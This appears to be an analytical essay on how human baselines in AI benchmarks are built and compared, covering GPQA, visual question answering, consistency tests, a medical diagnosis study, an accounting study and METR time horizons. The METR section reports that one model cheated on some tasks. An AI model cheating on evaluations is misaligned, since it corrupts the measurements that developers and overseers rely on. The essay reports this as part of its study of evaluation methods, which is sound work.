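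By 2026 the choice no longer affected the verdict. On September 1, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first, with 95.45%, or 189 of the 198 questions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 were within a point. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. Some of the remaining errors may be due to flawed questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined 165 of the questions and flagged six on which stronger models tended to agree on an answer other than the official one. The official answers may still be right, since the question writers designed the wrong options to be tempting. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also reports that Epoch AI found the large majority of Diamond questions valid. Still, the six flagged questions are 3.6% of those examined, and the top model missed only 4.5% of the test, so doubtful questions could account for most of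 the leading models' errors.

### An average of specialists is not a person

The 65% expert score on GPQA is an average across specialists who answered questions in their own fields, with physicists answering physics questions and chemists answering chemistry questions. A physicist who took the entire test would be a non-expert on most of it. If each science supplied a third of the questions, and the physicist scored 65% in physics and 34% elsewhere, the total would be 44%. GPT-4 scored 39% in 2023, which was 26 points below the expert average but would have been only five points below this physicist, who also had a web browser. The usual comparison sets one model against a panel of specialists, so it overstates how well a single person would do.

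An average across fields can also hide a machine's weaker subjects. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. It did not publish its experts' scores by field, but if the chemists among them scored near the group's average, o1 did worse than the chemists despite beating "PhDs" overall. In that case, the overall lead, which came from physics, would mislead someone who wanted a chemist's opinion.

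GPQA also measures different things in different fields. From the New World argues that it tests the retrieval of specialist knowledge, not reasoning. That description fits biology better than physics. OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, beat the earlier GPT-4o by 33 points in physics but only 8 in biology. Presumably more of the physics questions require a derivation, while more of the biology questions depend on knowing a particular fact.

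OpenAI wrote that the result did not mean that o1 was "more capable than a PhD in all respects", only that it was better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, recalled in the interview with Rein a period when benchmarks put models at PhD level but the models weren't helpful when people tried to use them. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 92% on GPQA but only 25% on 60 research tasks that PhD scientists had written, where a pass required at least 7 of 10 points on a marking guide. These tasks were much harder for GPT-5.2 than GPQA's multiple-choice questions. But OpenAI gave no human score for them and had thrown out some tasks that its own models could already do, so the 25% doesn't show that a typical scientist would have passed more.

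### One set of pictures, four human scores

Even when the right people take a test, the conditions under which they take it can determine whether humans or models score higher. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *HumanVQA* for visual question answering, in which a person or model answers a question about an image. They first read 101 reports that introduced such benchmarks. Fifty-two had no human baseline. Of the 49 that had one, 28 didn't give the number of participants, only one stated a time limit and only one stated the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues point out that the original studies may have been careful, but a reader can't reconstruct what the participants did.

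Kang and colleagues then ran an experiment to see how much these details matter. They took 96 questions from each of ten benchmarks and reduced each question to two possible answers so that guessing would always score 50%. A hundred people online and 20 in a laboratory each answered 240 questions. In half the trials, the image appeared for 80 milliseconds, long enough to get the gist of a scene but generally too short for people to move their eyes. In the rest, people looked for as long as they liked. The question came either before the image or only after it. They rotated the questions so that each one appeared under all four conditions. Another 33 people answered 192 of the questions with the benchmarks' original two to five options.

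| Image shown | Question first shown | All 960, two options | 192 questions, two options | Same 192, original options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% | 59.2% | 41.1% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 68.7% | 62.3% | 41.5% |
| As long as wanted | After the image | 75.8% | 67.2% | 51.0% |
| As long as wanted | Before the image | 81.0% | 73.6% | 57.8% |

Thirteen of the 20 models tested beat people who had only a glimpse and did not see the question first, but only six of those also beat people who read the question first and took their time. Whether the other seven beat people therefore depended on how the people were tested. The number of answer options mattered even more. Restoring the original options lowered people's scores by 16 to 21 points and models' scores by 18 to 26, so a study that gave one side two options and the other four could show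 a large gap between people and models of equal ability.

Kang and colleagues recommend the last row as the standard, since a model also receives the question together with the image. This is reasonable, but people were still at a disadvantage on some questions because the images were at most 6.7 inches wide and they could not zoom in. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, people scored 60.6%, barely above guessing, while the benchmark's makers had reported a human score of 98.95%. V* and two other benchmarks of real-world scenes made up 30% of all the questions, but 76% of those that the stronger models got right and most people got wrong. Some of the models' apparent advantage in vision was probably due to the small size at which people saw the images.

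Other published human scores were not all reproduced equally closely. On Winoground, which tests whether a caption matches a picture, people came within two points of the published 89.5%. On MMVP they scored 82.5% against a published 95.7%, even though the published figure should be lower because it counts a pair of questions only if both answers are right. The samples and formats differed, so these are rough comparisons. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 93.5% over all ten benchmarks, well above people in every viewing condition. The conditions affected the size of this gap more than its direction, though nobody has yet repeated the test with zooming.

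### Easy questions, sixteen times over

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from questions that are easy for people. One task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and at least three of four people got it right. For each question they also wrote variants that changed names, order or layout but kept the logic, and a model had to get each variant wrong too. The final set has 136 original questions with three variants each, or 544 questions in all.

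People answered only the original questions. They worked at their own pace with pen and paper, typically taking about a minute, and neither they nor the models could use calculators, code or web search. They got 90.8% right. Selection raised this score, as it did the validators' score on GPQA Diamond. People scored 80.3% on all 315 candidate questions, but every question that two or more of the four had missed was dropped, so the score on the remaining questions could not be below 75%. A new group would probably do somewhat worse than 90.8%.

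Each model answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues used these answers to calculate the chance that a model would be right on all 16 tries at a family of questions, with four tries per question.

| | One try | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
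| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| People | 90.8% (original questions) | Not measured |

The first five models are the most consistent of the 18 tested. They got 96% to 98% right on a single try but averaged 86% when every answer had to be right. All five scored 100% when one correct answer in 16 was enough. The same answers can support the claim that the models have mastered these tasks or the claim that they fail on one family in seven.

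Which score to use depends on how the answers are used. If a person can see at a glance that a count is wrong and ask again, the best of several tries is a fair measure of what the model contributes. If software acts on each answer unchecked, a rare error will eventually get through, so consistency matters more. Measuring consistency also separates models that look similar on one try. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind over 16 tries, though part of the larger gap came from refusals. Opus 5.5 declined to answer 1.6% of the time, and counting those refusals as correct would raise its 16-try score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

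The 16-try score combines consistent and inconsistent errors. Gemini 4 Neon was wrong 3.2% of the time. It passed 86% of the families, but would have passed only 59% (0.968¹⁶) if its errors had fallen at random, so they must have been concentrated on particular questions. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Asking several times and taking the most common answer would help with many of the inconsistent answers, but not with the consistent errors.

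The 86% figure does not prove that models are less dependable than people, because nobody gave people the 16-try test. If people's errors were independent slips, a person who is right 90.8% of the time would get all 16 right only 21% of the time. If each person could either always solve a family or never solve it, the figure would be 91%. The leading models fall between these extremes. A reviewer attributed every error in the final human baseline to the person rather than the wording of the question, but either explanation is still possible, since a person could have miscounted once through haste or could misunderstand the task every time.

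People and models also had trouble with different questions. Among the candidate questions, people did worst on mathematics and rule-following (76%) and best on vision (84%). On the final questions, models scored 98% on mathematics and rule-following and 83% on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, compared with 0.81 across the tasks in *AppSci-Bench*. Question selection could have contributed to the negative correlation, because each question had to look easy for people and be one that a model got wrong.

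The weakness in vision also appears outside this benchmark. About 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* were errors of visual perception, and Stanford HAI reports that people read analog clocks correctly about 90% of the time, while the best model in March 2026 scored 50.6%. More reasoning does little to improve vision. When Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high reasoning effort, its 16-try score rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 67% to 70% on vision.

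Barnes advises caution about trends on such benchmarks. When questions are chosen because current models fail them, some of those failures are flukes, so later models tend to improve abruptly even without much general progress. Sixteen of the 18 models in the study came out after Kelly and colleagues had finished collecting questions, and their high scores on a single try may be partly due to this effect. The effect makes the benchmark better for finding current weaknesses than for measuring the speed of progress.

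### Difficulty as a share of the world's population

All these human scores change with the recruits. The world-population scale that Romero and colleagues propose would avoid this. If p is the share of people worldwide who would succeed at a task, the task's level is

L = −log_B(p)

where B is the base, the factor by which success becomes rarer from one level to the next. With B = 10, a task that everybody can do is at level 0, one that 10% can do is at level 1, and one that 1% can do is at level 2. In another version of the formula the level is half a step higher, so the 1% task is at 2.5, but the distance between any two tasks stays the same.

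On such a scale, a reading task and a logic task at level 2 would be equally rare achievements, and a new benchmark wouldn't need its own group of recruits. But a question that few people can answer isn't necessarily difficult. About one person in 20,000 speaks Icelandic, so a simple question in Icelandic would be at level 4.3, although a child in Reykjavik could answer it. Guessing, by contrast, would make hard questions look easy. A quarter of the world would get a four-option question right by chance, which would keep even the hardest GPQA question near level 0.6 unless the scale corrected for guessing.

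No test has been given to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues started from five public sources. Two are the international school assessments PISA, for 15-year-olds, and TIMSS, for fourth and eighth graders. The others are ICAR, a set of open reasoning tests; a two-minute reasoning test from the medical database UK Biobank; and ReliabilityBench, which has 401 questions with success rates for adults. For each question, the researchers gave a language model the text, the success rate and a description of the people tested, then asked it to estimate the success rate for the whole world. They told it to allow for age, schooling, language, health and what people forget after leaving school.

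They checked the method on groups whose results they already knew. A language model was given the results of one subgroup, such as the younger participants, and estimated the success rate of everybody who took the test. On ICAR, the estimates from five language models were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 points when the subgroup's own rate was used as the estimate. On TIMSS, which covers many countries, the models' estimates were off by 12 to 16 points. The unadjusted subgroup rates were better than these estimates for ranking the TIMSS questions by difficulty. Their correlation with the true rates was about 0.83, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for the models' estimates.

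Estimating the world's success rate is also much harder than passing this check. Each subgroup was part of the larger group whose score the model had to estimate, and everybody in both had taken the test. The world's population includes many adults who never finished school, and there is no true figure to check an estimate for them against. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that language models have Western and English-speaking biases and that the errors grew with cultural distance. *HumanVQA* gives another reason to doubt such estimates. Kang and colleagues asked 12 models to predict what people would answer under each viewing condition. The models' accuracy changed by at most 3 points between conditions, while people's changed by 14.

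Even small errors matter at the top of the scale. Overestimating a success rate by four percentage points moves a task from level 0.30 to 0.27 if half the world can do it, but from level 2 to 1.3 if only 1% can. Measuring a level-4 task directly would require testing about 100,000 randomly chosen people to find ten who succeed. Yet the hardest tasks are the most useful for comparing today's models, which already answer nearly all of GPQA Diamond correctly.

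The proposal has already been useful for checking other scales. Romero and colleagues started from an existing system that rates the demands of a task in 18 areas and assumes that the people who can handle each level are ten times rarer than those who can handle the level below. By their estimates, the factor was about 32 for the volume of material and 5.1 for knowledge. At those rates, one person in 33,000 could do a level-3 task if the difficulty lay in volume, compared with one in 133 if it lay in knowledge. For comprehension the factor was close to 1, so almost as many people could do the tasks rated as harder as could do the easier ones. After adjusting for these differences, they found that current models compare better with people in knowledge than in other areas. The exact factors depend on the language models' estimates, but a level-3 score clearly shouldn't be assumed to mean the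 same thing for every ability.

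## Doctors and accountants tested without their usual support

The non-experts who took GPQA could search the web freely. In two other studies, professionals had less help than they normally have at work, and AI systems scored far higher on the same tests. In June 2025, Microsoft announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) that its diagnostic system had solved up to 85% of a set of difficult medical cases, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. The other study comes from Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI models. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on accounting tasks on which licensed accountants averaged about 37%.

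### How Microsoft simulated a patient

The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes detailed accounts of difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 of these cases, from 2017 to 2025, into an interactive test. The doctor or model starts with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 52-year-old man in Argentina with a fever and failing lungs. The doctor or model can then ask about the patient's history or examination, order a test by name, or commit to a single diagnosis.

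A language model with access to the full case answers the requests and reveals a finding only if the participant asks for it specifically. Participants often ordered tests that the patient's real doctors had never run. At first the model replied that such results were not available, but this hinted that the participant was on the wrong track. Nori and colleagues therefore had it invent results consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, but agreed that none gave away the diagnosis.

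Another model graded each final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counted as correct, because the patient's treatment would have been largely the same. When physicians regraded 112 diagnoses, they disagreed with the model on only five, and in four of those they thought it was too strict.

The costs were simulated too. Consecutive questions counted as one $300 visit, and ordering a test ended the visit. Software matched each test to a standard billing code and looked up the price on a large American health system's 2023 list. A doctor who asked three questions, ordered a scan and then asked two more questions would incur $600 plus the price of the scan.

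### Two claims from different settings

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and another argues against the top one. Nori and colleagues ran the panel at several levels of spending.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
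| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

King and Nori wrote that MAI-DxO was both more accurate than the physicians and cheaper. That is true of the budget setting, which cost 19% less than the physicians. The most accurate setting, which scored 85.5%, cost 2.4 times as much as the physicians because it included the tests that several panels ordered. Quoting the highest accuracy together with the saving is therefore misleading, because no setting that Microsoft tested achieved both.

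The scores also cover different cases, since the machines attempted all 304 and the physicians attempted only the 56 most recent. This probably didn't help the machines, because Nori and colleagues found that the machines tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set. Most of the 56 came out after the machines' training data ended, so memory of the published answers can't explain the result.

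### The same ban on both sides

The 21 physicians practised in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. The physicians also worked without colleagues or textbooks. Banning searches made sense because the cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. Nori and colleagues also wanted to measure what the doctors could do by themselves, which King and Nori call "raw human performance".

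Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that the resources the doctors were denied are central to modern medical practice. The models couldn't search either, but this was probably a much bigger handicap for the doctors. A doctor has little reason to memorize the signs of a disease that appears once in a career, because looking them up takes a few minutes. A language model has already absorbed a large part of the medical literature in training and can draw on it during the test.

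The worry about leaked answers justified keeping the published cases from the doctors, but not withholding everything else. Microsoft could have given them an offline medical library or used cases the journal had not yet published. Either would have come closer to normal working conditions without giving away any answers.

The doctors' pace may also have lowered their scores. They had no time limit, but Nori and colleagues asked them to complete as many cases as possible. Each doctor completed about 36 cases, which took roughly seven hours of work. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, whereas hospital doctors can spend days on a similar patient.

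The choice of doctors also mattered, because the 17 primary care physicians and four hospital generalists would normally refer many such patients to a specialist. Microsoft compared a system that covers every specialty with doctors who each worked alone, whereas GPQA compared a single model with a panel of specialists. Nori and colleagues ask whether the right comparison is with an individual physician or a whole hospital team. That depends on whether the patient would otherwise rely on a lone generalist in a remote clinic or a team in a teaching hospital.

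The system would probably still outscore generalists who had their usual support, though its lead might shrink. The best of the 21 doctors got 41% right, about half the system's score. If reference books and more time had doubled the doctors' average to 40%, the system would still have been right about twice as often. o3 scored 78.6% without the simulated panel, so the panel was not the main reason for the lead. But the study gives no evidence that the system beats a team of specialists who can consult one another and look things up.

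### Rare diseases and ordinary patients

Doctors call an unlikely diagnosis a zebra, after the advice that the sound of hooves usually means a horse. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asked whether the system was good at finding zebras but not at recognizing horses. The journal picks cases because they are difficult and instructive, which can widen the gap between doctors and machines. A doctor and a machine might each diagnose 95% of common complaints correctly, while the doctor diagnoses only 20% of rare diseases and the machine 80%. A test made up of rare diseases would then show a 60-point gap that most patients would never notice.

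The cases also included no healthy patients and nobody with a harmless complaint, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge, so the study couldn't measure false alarms. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a disease of this kind, and a system finds 85% of these patients but wrongly diagnoses one in 2% of everyone else. Among 100,000 patients, it would be right about 85 and raise false alarms about 1,998, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. It would still score 85% on Microsoft's test, because every patient in that test is ill.

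The system might still do very well with ordinary patients, and it might raise fewer false alarms than a doctor. Researchers would have to test it on the patients who come to a clinic on a normal day, against doctors with their usual resources. King and Nori of Microsoft also asked for evidence from real clinical settings at the time, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company saw the system as a complement to doctors.

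### Twelve accountants close the books

Mercor's study based its tasks on "closing the books", the monthly routine in which a company's accountants check that its records agree, correct errors and produce final figures. Barton hired 12 certified public accountants with an average of about five and a half years' experience. Barton calls them "junior", which understates their qualifications. In each of four scenarios, they had to search a company's files for the right numbers, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

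The accountants' scores on individual tasks ranged from 0% to about 90%, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, each in under 10 minutes. Barton had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but dropped the comparison because the model already scored 100% alone, which left no room for improvement.

AI models had only recently overtaken the accountants. OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average of 37% in spring 2025, and GPT-5 later reached about 69%. Some cheaper models still scored below the accountants in October 2026.

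Mercor has a commercial interest in the subject. It says it works with leading AI labs to train their models using human expertise, so the labs whose models it compares with people are also potential customers. Barton concludes that benchmarks should move toward work that people can't do or can't afford to do, which would suit a company that builds difficult benchmarks. But Barton is open about the study's weaknesses, and writes that Mercor considered not publishing the results because readers might misinterpret them.

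### Why the accountants scored so low

The four tasks were simplified versions of tasks from an AI benchmark presented in *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026). Accountants wrote traps into the original tasks. In one, a law firm has recorded $23,500 in fees for outside attorneys as an ordinary expense, when it should have recorded them as costs advanced for a client. The rule for this is in an addendum to another document. Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 found the bills and the ledger but never opened the addendum, and it met 11 of the task's 24 grading criteria.

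The graders look only at the final answer, so one overlooked number can make every figure that depends on it wrong. Suppose a table has ten figures and eight of them include the same total. An accountant who leaves one invoice out of that total scores 20%, even if every later step is correct. A manager might fix the table in five minutes, so the score doesn't mean that 80% of the work is useless.

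The accountants also had no coworkers to ask and no experience with the law firm. Someone who had kept its books for a year would probably know how it treats outside attorneys, or would ask a partner. Claude didn't have this knowledge either, but it could reread all the files in minutes. As with the ban on searching, the loss is greater for people, who normally rely on what they have picked up at work.

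None of this surprised the task writers, who had expected junior accountants to average 30% and mid-level ones 55%. One of them told Barton that the traps were realistic but that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results".

There is also evidence that accountants can do this kind of work almost perfectly. To check their answer key, Benchek and colleagues gave 20 tasks from the full benchmark to independent experts who had never seen them and had only the instructions and the company's files. The experts' answers matched the key on 273 of 276 criteria (98.9%). The best model in the same paper, Claude Fable 5, met an average of 56.4% of the criteria across all 160 tasks. On these figures, people are far ahead, which is the reverse of the October result.

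That comparison isn't fair either. The experts attempted only 20 of the tasks, and their purpose was to find mistakes in the answer key, not to measure how well a typical accountant performs under set conditions. But it shows that people can avoid the traps. The 37% is the score of 12 people working alone in unfamiliar files, and other accountants working under other conditions could score far higher.

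### How the choice of questions tilts a comparison

Benchek and colleagues started with 599 candidate tasks, but leading models' scores were consistently too high to distinguish the models easily. They therefore kept only the companies whose tasks had the lowest scores, using Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for the filtering. The full pool could have supported a headline that AI does most accounting tasks well, while the filtered tasks could support one that the best model misses nearly half the criteria.

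An example shows how this kind of filtering affects a comparison with people. Half of a pool of questions are easy and half are hard. People and a model each correctly answer 90% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones. A test maker then keeps only the questions the model got wrong, and eight-ninths of those are hard. A later model correctly answers all the easy questions and 90% of the hard ones.

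| | All questions | Questions the first model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 55% | 0% |
| People | 55% | 28% |
| Later model | 95% | 91% |

People and the first model are equally good, but people appear to be 28 points ahead on the questions that remain after filtering out those the model can do. If the first model tried the remaining questions again, and its errors on each type were random, it would also get 28%. The filter therefore makes the first model look worse than people. It favors the later model, which leads people by 40 points on the full pool and by 63 on the remaining questions, because the filter removed mostly easy questions, on which people do nearly as well as the later model.

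Claude Opus 5 is like the later model, since it was not one of the three used for the filtering. Selection therefore probably widened its lead over the accountants, although Mercor may have undone some of this effect by simplifying the tasks. The choice of rare medical cases also favored the machine, even though the journal's editors weren't thinking of machines. A filter can also favor people, as it did for *Humanity's First Exam*.

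Leaving tasks out for practical reasons can also affect a comparison. Before filtering, Benchek and colleagues removed 24 tasks that lacked some information and where the right response was to ask a question or refuse. They did so because there were few such tasks and a person would have had to answer the model's questions. But knowing when to ask is part of an accountant's job, and if people are better at it than models, the omission favors the models.

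### What the 100% covers

Claude's perfect score is weak evidence of how it would do on other accounting work, even similar work. On the full benchmark, Claude Fable 5 completed a task without any error only 9.5% of the time, and no model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks correctly on all eight attempts. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* lists a top score of 71.5% on a version with 100 tasks. In auditing, *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) gave 11 models 45 tasks modelled on common audit work. The best two, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, met every criterion 69% and 66% of the time. All 11 models met more than 85% of the individual criteria on average, so their typical output was mostly right but often needed a correction.

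Those scores have no human baseline, so they don't show that accountants would do better, only that a company couldn't file the models' work unchecked. Somebody usually checks a junior accountant's work too, so the practical question is how much checking the models need compared with a junior accountant.

On the four tasks Mercor tested, Claude was more accurate, faster and cheaper than the accountants. Barton puts the cost per criterion met at $0.21 for Claude and $10.35 for the accountants, based on the median American accountant's wage. This 49-fold difference reflects the accountants' low accuracy as well as their wages. If they had met every criterion in the same number of hours, their cost would have been roughly $3.80 per criterion, still about 18 times Claude's.

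The cost gap would narrow further if someone had to check Claude's figures. Suppose a reviewer paid $40 an hour spends one minute on each figure, and the perfect accountant needs no reviewer. Claude's cost rises to $0.88 per criterion, and the accountant's is still more than four times as high. Better conditions could therefore remove Claude's lead in accuracy on these tasks, but they would remove its lead in cost only if they also made the accountants several times faster.

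## Human working time as a measure of task difficulty

Mercor timed its accountants to compare their speed with Claude's. METR, the evaluation group, instead uses people's working time to measure how hard a task is. It times skilled people on a task, treats their time as the task's length, and then finds the length at which a given AI model has a 50% chance of success, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and people now cite its chart of horizons against release dates in most debates about how fast AI is improving.

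Like Watt's horsepower, the time horizon rates machines by a job that people or animals used to do. A task's length is the time it takes a person, so a task that takes a person an hour counts as an hour-long task even if a model finishes it in 30 seconds. Since all the models attempt the same tasks, their horizons are measured in the same unit.

### From stopwatch times to a horizon

The version of the test that METR used through the spring of 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each consists of written instructions and a program that scores the answer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians who reanalyzed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that about four people typically attempted each task. METR calculates the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. For three people, this is the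 cube root of the product of their times. One very slow person raises the geometric mean less than they would raise an ordinary average. According to METR, using ordinary averages would make the estimated task lengths about 25% longer.

Each model then makes several attempts at every task, typically eight. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task of length t. The curve has two adjustable numbers, h and β. The 50% horizon, h, is the task length at which p is one half, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is fitted against the logarithm of human time, so only the ratio t/h matters, and going from 10 to 20 minutes has the same effect on the odds of success as going from 10 to 20 hours. METR picks the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely,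 and gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble many others in the set.

In an invented example, four people try a task. Three finish in 40, 80 and 160 minutes, and the fourth gives up. METR's method excludes the fourth person and sets the task's length at the geometric mean of the other times, which is 80 minutes. A model then tries this task and three others, with lengths of 5, 20 and 320 minutes, eight times each.

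| Task length | Successes in 8 attempts | Observed rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 8 | 100% | 97% |
| 20 minutes | 6 | 75% | 85% |
| 80 minutes | 5 | 63% | 52% |
| 320 minutes | 1 | 13% | 16% |

The best fit has β at about 1.2 and h, the model's 50% horizon, at 84 minutes. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β), or 27 minutes. A failure on an easy task flattens the curve, which lowers the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. If the model had failed once on the five-minute task, its 50% horizon would have been 74 minutes and its 80% horizon 15 minutes.

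### From two seconds to the end of the scale

In METR's first results, OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 had a horizon of about two seconds, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025 had a horizon of about 50 minutes. This is a 1,500-fold increase in six years, or an average of one doubling every seven months. OpenAI's o3 soon reached nearly two hours, GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes by the end of the year.

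By then METR was running short of hard tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. A January 2026 revision, Time Horizon 1.1, enlarged the set and raised the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A month later, Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert explains that only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long.

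In June METR could not give a firm figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The last figure is nine times the length of the longest task in the set, which is about 30 hours.

Even the figures METR stood behind are imprecise. For Opus 4.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the upper end is 11 times the lower. METR calculates these intervals by randomly resampling its existing tasks, refitting the curve and seeing how much the estimate changes. One of the researchers behind the original paper wrote in a note for METR that the true value could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours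 for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

A few tasks can change the result a lot. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon without the publicly available tasks, it fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from a handful of machine learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR found that the model was good at similar tasks elsewhere, so its high scores may not be due to having seen them in training. Both horizon estimates are well within the interval.

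METR replaced the old chart in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, and that the earlier chart showed a doubling every four months, much faster than the original rate. Models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. METR still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier.

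### What a 12-hour horizon does not mean

The time horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people. METR rejects the common reading of the chart as a record of how long an AI can work by itself. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they can write in one go what a programmer would build up in steps. A model with a 12-hour horizon might therefore finish a task that takes a person 12 hours in only two. A model also doesn't reach a long horizon by doing many short tasks in a row. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could share them out. METR has in mind tasks that can't be divided this way, such as repairing a complicated system in which every fix exposes another fault.

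The horizon also applies only to the kinds of task that METR tested. In follow-up work, METR found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, largely because of the models' poor vision. A model with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of one to three minutes for such computer use. METR's researcher put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes. Horizons in different fields have risen at similar rates, but a single number quoted for "AI" is the horizon for software tasks.

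Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people who share the chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR itself denies that an eight-hour horizon would mean AI could do everybody's job. Its tasks need no background knowledge of a particular company or program, so the right comparison is with a new hire or a freelancer. Suppose a new hire needs two hours to repair a fault, mostly to find out how the program works, while the person who wrote the program needs 15 minutes. For that person's employer, a model with a two-hour horizon replaces 15 minutes of work. Mercor's accountants, like the new hire, lacked this kind of background knowledge.

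METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. A program can score the answers, whereas an employee has to satisfy colleagues and customers whose wishes may be vague. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that they did substantially worse when their work was judged as a whole instead of scored automatically. Because automatic grading also helps developers train models, the models are likely to be better at such tasks than at work that is equally hard for people but has no automatic grader.

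Finally, success half the time is not enough for most purposes. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Some work is worth handing over only if a model succeeds more than 98% of the time, and METR can't measure a horizon at that success rate. METR would need about 300 varied tasks at each length. Nearly all of them would have to be free of mistakes, because if 2% were faulty, no model could score 99%.

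A 50% success rate can average together tasks that a model always completes and tasks that it always fails. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole data set. When a model tried a task several times, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent and succeeded at the rate the curve predicts. This consistency helps users who can find out which tasks a model handles, but it also means that retrying a failed task often won't help.

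### The people behind the hours

The people METR hired were skilled professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the models, which makes this one of the more careful human baselines in AI research. METR asked them to work as fast as possible and, in the original study, paid extra for speed or success. METR concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. If such engineers took half as long on every task, the models' time horizons would also halve, even though the models themselves hadn't changed.

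METR has no usable human times for many of its tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of the tasks have an expert's estimate instead of measured times, either because nobody tried the task or because too few people succeeded. Most of the longest tasks lack measured times, and the newest models' horizons fall in that range.

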